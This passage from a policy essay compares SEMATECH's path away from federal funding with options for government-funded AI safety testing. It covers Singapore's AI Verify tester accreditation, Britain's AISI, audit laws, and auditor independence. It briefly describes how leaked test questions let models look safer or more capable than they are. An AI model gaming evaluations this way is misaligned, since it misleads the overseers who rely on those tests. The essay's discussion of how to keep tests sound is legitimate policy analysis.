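By 1992 SEMATECH was using only about 60% of its factory's capacity. Bill George, a Motorola executive who became its chief operating officer in 1991, kept a notebook page headed "Reasons we should have a fab" (a chip factory). He found enough reasons to keep it open but gave up the ability to produce chips in volume, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991). GAO thought a proper study of the suppliers at the start might have led SEMATECH to build a cheaper factory for testing individual machines. A government planning a large AI testing centre should likewise start by finding out what developers' own teams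 already do well.

### From making chips to setting standards

In its new role, SEMATECH agreed performance targets with equipment makers, helped pay for new machines and tested them. It also wrote common methods for judging machines, so suppliers had to customise less for each buyer. By the early 1990s it was holding more than 200 meetings a year on chip manufacturing, according to *Implementing the CHIPS Act* by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

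One cheap and useful service was "blind benchmarking". Members submitted about 50 measures of their factories' performance, and each could recognise its own figures but not anyone else's. One company found it was paying more for electricity than any other member and negotiated a lower rate. AI developers could use the same method to compare how quickly they fix reported jailbreaks, although with so few companies they might guess whose figures were whose.

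SEMATECH also helped the industry's trade association produce a national roadmap setting out which technical problems chip makers would need to solve and when. Companies, universities and government laboratories could then plan their own research around it, so by this point SEMATECH was helping to direct work it neither carried out nor funded.

Funding other companies created new problems. SEMATECH put $75 million into GCA, an American maker of machines that print circuit patterns on wafers, but GCA still closed. Robert Graham, who ran an equipment company with no SEMATECH contracts, complained that the consortium was choosing the industry's winners by backing one company for each technology, usually the biggest. Some contract money also went back to SEMATECH's own members, though SEMATECH said this was only 4% to 5%. An AI programme that subsidises testing firms could face the same complaints,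 so it should publish how it chooses them.

### The exit from federal money

The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that SEMATECH's members expected to take over all the funding when the federal money ran out. In 1992 GAO suggested that the government could end the subsidy when American companies matched Japan's equipment, costs and yields, or could reduce its share each year. SEMATECH's officials suggested continuing the subsidy until one of the largest members left because it no longer gained enough.

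That last rule would be bad for a safety programme. If a developer left because the tests were finding too many problems, its departure would end the public funding for those tests.

DARPA proposed giving SEMATECH $80 million in 1993 and then spending the same sum each year on whichever chip manufacturing projects best met defence needs. SEMATECH could have competed for that money but would have lost its guaranteed share. Its officials objected that the change would favour research that companies could not use for a decade or more.

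SEMATECH gave up its federal subsidy even though Congress had kept funding it. In July 1994 its board voted to seek a new relationship with the government, and the consortium said it would move to a "project management and coordination role". The Los Angeles Times' *Sematech May Begin Phasing Out $90 Million in Federal Funding* reported that the change would take at least two years. By October SEMATECH was preparing to announce that it would give up the $90 million a year by late 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1994).

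Moore says the decision surprised people in Washington, "where programs seem to have a life of their own". It can't have surprised all of them, because a month before the vote Arati Prabhakar, who had been the government's main contact with SEMATECH, said publicly that it needed an "exit strategy".

The last federal appropriation was $50 million, late in the 1996 financial year. SEMATECH (1997) reports total contributions of $848 million from the US government and $863 million from members. It also reports that the government collected more than $34.7 billion in tax from the member companies, but that figure does not measure the return on the subsidy, because profitable chip makers would have paid tax without SEMATECH.

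By 1998 the consortium was running on private money, with 500 staff, down from about 800. Its budget had fallen to around $140 million a year, according to Tech Monitor. That was still more than the roughly $90 million a year that members had previously paid, although some of the money may have come from the foreign companies that joined that year.

SEMATECH also changed its stated mission, which in 1993 was to keep the United States first in the global chip industry. In February 1996, with its subsidy about to end, it adopted a new mission to "create shared competitive advantage" for its members. SEMATECH explained that non-members had gained considerably from its earlier work because they could buy the improved machines on equal terms, and that a private consortium had to put its members first.

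A safety programme would face the same pressure, so a government should get a binding promise to publish before it withdraws its money.

### Success or drift?

SEMATECH was private only briefly. In 2002 it set up a centre in Albany, New York. NY CREATES, which now runs the site, records a five-year investment of $210 million from the state and $193 million from the consortium and its members. New York offered SEMATECH $460 million of incentives in 2003 and 2008, according to Area Development's *Sematech Moves Two Chip Programs to Albany, New York* (2010). SEMATECH was founded to help American companies beat foreign ones, but by 2007 its 15 members included Samsung of South Korea, according to *Chip Consortium Plans $600M UAlbany Expansion* (2007).

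It broke up in 2015. Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC left, and in May a state university in New York absorbed what remained. An anonymous former member blamed New York's funding, saying it had weakened the companies' authority. Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor R&D Crisis?* gives another likely cause: mergers and rising costs had left few companies making the most advanced chips, so there were fewer possible partners.

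Benzmiller (2011), in *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs*, argues that the government had got a poor deal much earlier, receiving no tangible return on its money because it gave up the power to set the research agenda. The Defense Department had wanted progress on custom chips and advanced ways of printing circuits, but SEMATECH's members had other priorities. He still credits DARPA with contributions necessary to the consortium's commercial success.

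CSIS sees the same freedom as a strength, because a fixed contract would have tied SEMATECH to a factory plan that wasn't working. Both views are reasonable. The turn to suppliers was a sensible response to evidence, and giving up the subsidy in 1996 was an unusually clean end to public funding. But the consortium did drift in whom it served. A government funding AI safety could avoid this by specifying in the grant agreement which dangers the programme must cover and letting the programme's staff choose the methods.

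It is also unclear whether the exit had to take so long. David Mowery, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts that the federal commitment helped bring the companies together, but asks whether that required eight or nine years of payments, or whether a shorter grant or a long-term loan would have worked.

### Singapore's testing market

No AI safety programme is known to have completed a handover, in which others do the work without a subsidy and someone still checks its quality. Singapore has gone furthest, but its scheme covers products built on AI models, such as a bank's chatbot, rather than the frontier models themselves.

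Singapore's government released AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems, in May 2022. In June 2023 it set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit whose first members included Google, IBM and Microsoft, to develop the toolkit further. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government's technology regulator, owns the foundation, so companies gained influence over the work but did not take control of it.

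In February 2025 the foundation and the regulator began a pilot that matched companies using AI with specialist testing firms. It paired 17 companies with 16 testers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Infocomm Media Development Authority and AI Verify Foundation launched Global AI Assurance*. A continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed on 7 July. By May 2026, 30 applications in 14 industries had been tested under the two schemes, The Edge Singapore reported.

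EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the pilot found human experts essential at every stage, from designing a test to interpreting the results. This need for experts limits what a programme can achieve by publishing software. The head of Vulcan, a testing firm, said many testers simply run ready-made questions or attacks against a client's system, which he considered a useful start but not enough.

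Singapore's next step is therefore to accredit testers. In May 2026 the government announced a scheme to assess firms' technical skill, good standing and finances, using guidelines published that January. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported that seven firms, including EY and PwC, had expressed interest and that accreditation would be free. The scheme was due to open by the end of September, but there is no public record of a launch.

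When the sandbox opened in 2025, the organisers already intended to use it to develop accreditation, according to MLex's *Singapore announces global AI-assurance sandbox* (2025). Singapore has also proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, which builds on the toolkit and the sandbox, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. If other countries adopt the standard, an accredited firm could sell its tests abroad.

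Demand is the weak point. Thirty applications in 15 months is about two for each of the 16 testers, too few to sustain a firm. Free accreditation will not bring a firm more customers unless buyers start to insist on accredited tests.

### Britain's separate programmes

Britain has programmes at several of these stages, but they don't form a single sequence. In May 2024 AISI published Inspect, the software its staff use to test models. Anyone can use it for free and add new tests, so a university or a developer can repeat an AISI experiment without building its own system. Inspect doesn't give outsiders AISI's early access to unreleased models or its knowledge of threats.

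AISI has meanwhile expanded its own testing, and the £120 million announced in October 2026 will let it do more. That is sensible while so few other organisations can test frontier models, but it means AISI still does its most important work itself.

A separate part of the government has tried to build a market for AI assurance, the business of checking whether AI systems work as intended. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the technology department (DSIT), counted 524 companies in this market and valued their output at £1.01 billion in 2024. It estimated that this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to using AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year.

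The count overstates how ready the market is. DSIT says independent firms are a relatively small part of the market and face numerous barriers. A company that checks recruitment tools for bias may also have none of the skills needed to find out whether a frontier model could help design a pathogen.

In June 2026 the UK government and BCS, the professional body for computing, launched a consortium to build trust in AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). The roadmap dates from Keir Starmer's government, which left office in 2026, so a later government may not follow it.

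The Laboratory for AI Security Research is closer to ordinary co-funding. The government launched it in November 2024 to study AI's effects on national security, and hoped that industry would add to the initial £8.22 million. That initial funding is about 30% of the value of the Alignment Project. The total companies have added isn't publicly known, so outsiders can't tell whether the public money attracted private money or only paid for the first projects.

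### Laws that create customers

A law can require a test that a subsidy would only make cheaper. From 2028, developers covered by Illinois's law will have to buy annual audits, even if they don't think the audits are worth the price. Under a similar requirement, the developer in the earlier example that valued an assessment at £650,000 would have to pay £1 million for it.

But the law creates demand for audits that satisfy it, and these may not be careful. A developer that doesn't value the findings will look for the cheapest auditor it can lawfully use. The standard therefore has to exist before the requirement takes effect, and somebody has to check that auditors meet it. An annual audit also suits a company's lasting controls better than its models, since it may release several models between audits.

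California's 2026 auditor registry addresses the supply of auditors. A registry makes auditors easier to find and lets the state delist bad ones. It doesn't require developers to buy audits, and being listed doesn't prove an auditor's skill unless applicants have to pass a test.

Frontier testing may remain a very small market even with such laws. If six developers each bought a $3 million audit every year (again, an invented price), they would spend $18 million a year in total. That might support two or three specialist firms, but ten would struggle, and some would be tempted to win clients by being lenient.

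Firms also need confidence that the rules will take effect on schedule. The EU's AI Act makes an outside assessment compulsory for some high-risk systems. On 14 October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched assessments for AI products, including a pilot for biometric systems covered by the Act. By then the EU had postponed the relevant rules from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. BSI is large enough to withstand a 16-month delay, but a small firm that had hired staff for the original date might not survive.

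Some customers will pay for independent testing even if no law requires it. BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. But BSI sells that service, and saying you would value a check is much easier than paying for one. Insurers and large buyers could create steady demand by requiring independent tests in their contracts.

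### What may have to stay public

Some of the work may be impossible to hand over safely, because officials know things about weapons and hostile states that they can't share with a commercial tester. The US nuclear agency, for example, gave Anthropic only a list of warning signs. A government could grant security clearance to a few people at a private firm, but the firm would then depend on that government's permission, and foreign developers might not want the firm to test their models.

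Publication can also spoil a test. If the questions and answers are online, a developer may train its next model on them, even by accident. A model trained on answers about viruses will look more knowledgeable than it is, and one trained on examples of good behaviour may look safer. Programmes can publish the software and a few sample questions, keep the other questions private and replace them regularly.

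Each organisation that holds the private test questions adds to the risk of a leak. If each has a 3% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance that at least one of ten does so is about 26%. Handing the test to many small firms could therefore ruin it, when a single public body could have used it for years. One solution is to let accredited firms run models through the test without seeing the questions.

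Independence is also at risk when developers pay their examiners, as Anthropic does with Accenture. There is good evidence for this from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher.

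For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of who pays. AI tests are also harder to repeat than chimney readings. But the result supports a common fund for AI evaluators, and a public body would be well placed to hold the fund and repeat some of the tests.

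### Paying for good

A government could also decide never to withdraw, as with the Health Effects Institute, where half the funding is public and helps make the findings credible.

The objection to a permanent subsidy is that it is hard to end when it stops being useful. Staff and members will both defend it, and it may replace money the developers would have spent themselves. A fixed renewal date would help, with an outside review of whether private testers could by then do the work as well. The review should have its own budget, so that the programme isn't judging whether it is still needed.

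For frontier AI, it would probably be best to divide the work between private firms and a public body. The firms could take over routine testing of finished products, which is work customers may pay for. The public body would keep the secret tests, check the private testers and retain enough staff to run its own tests on a model. SAFA, the developers' planned standards body, could help, but it shouldn't be the only check on auditors its own members pay.

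The permanent part need not cost much. If a government paid half the cost of the evaluator teams described earlier, its share would be $7.2 million a year, or 8% of the annual subsidy that SEMATECH gave up.
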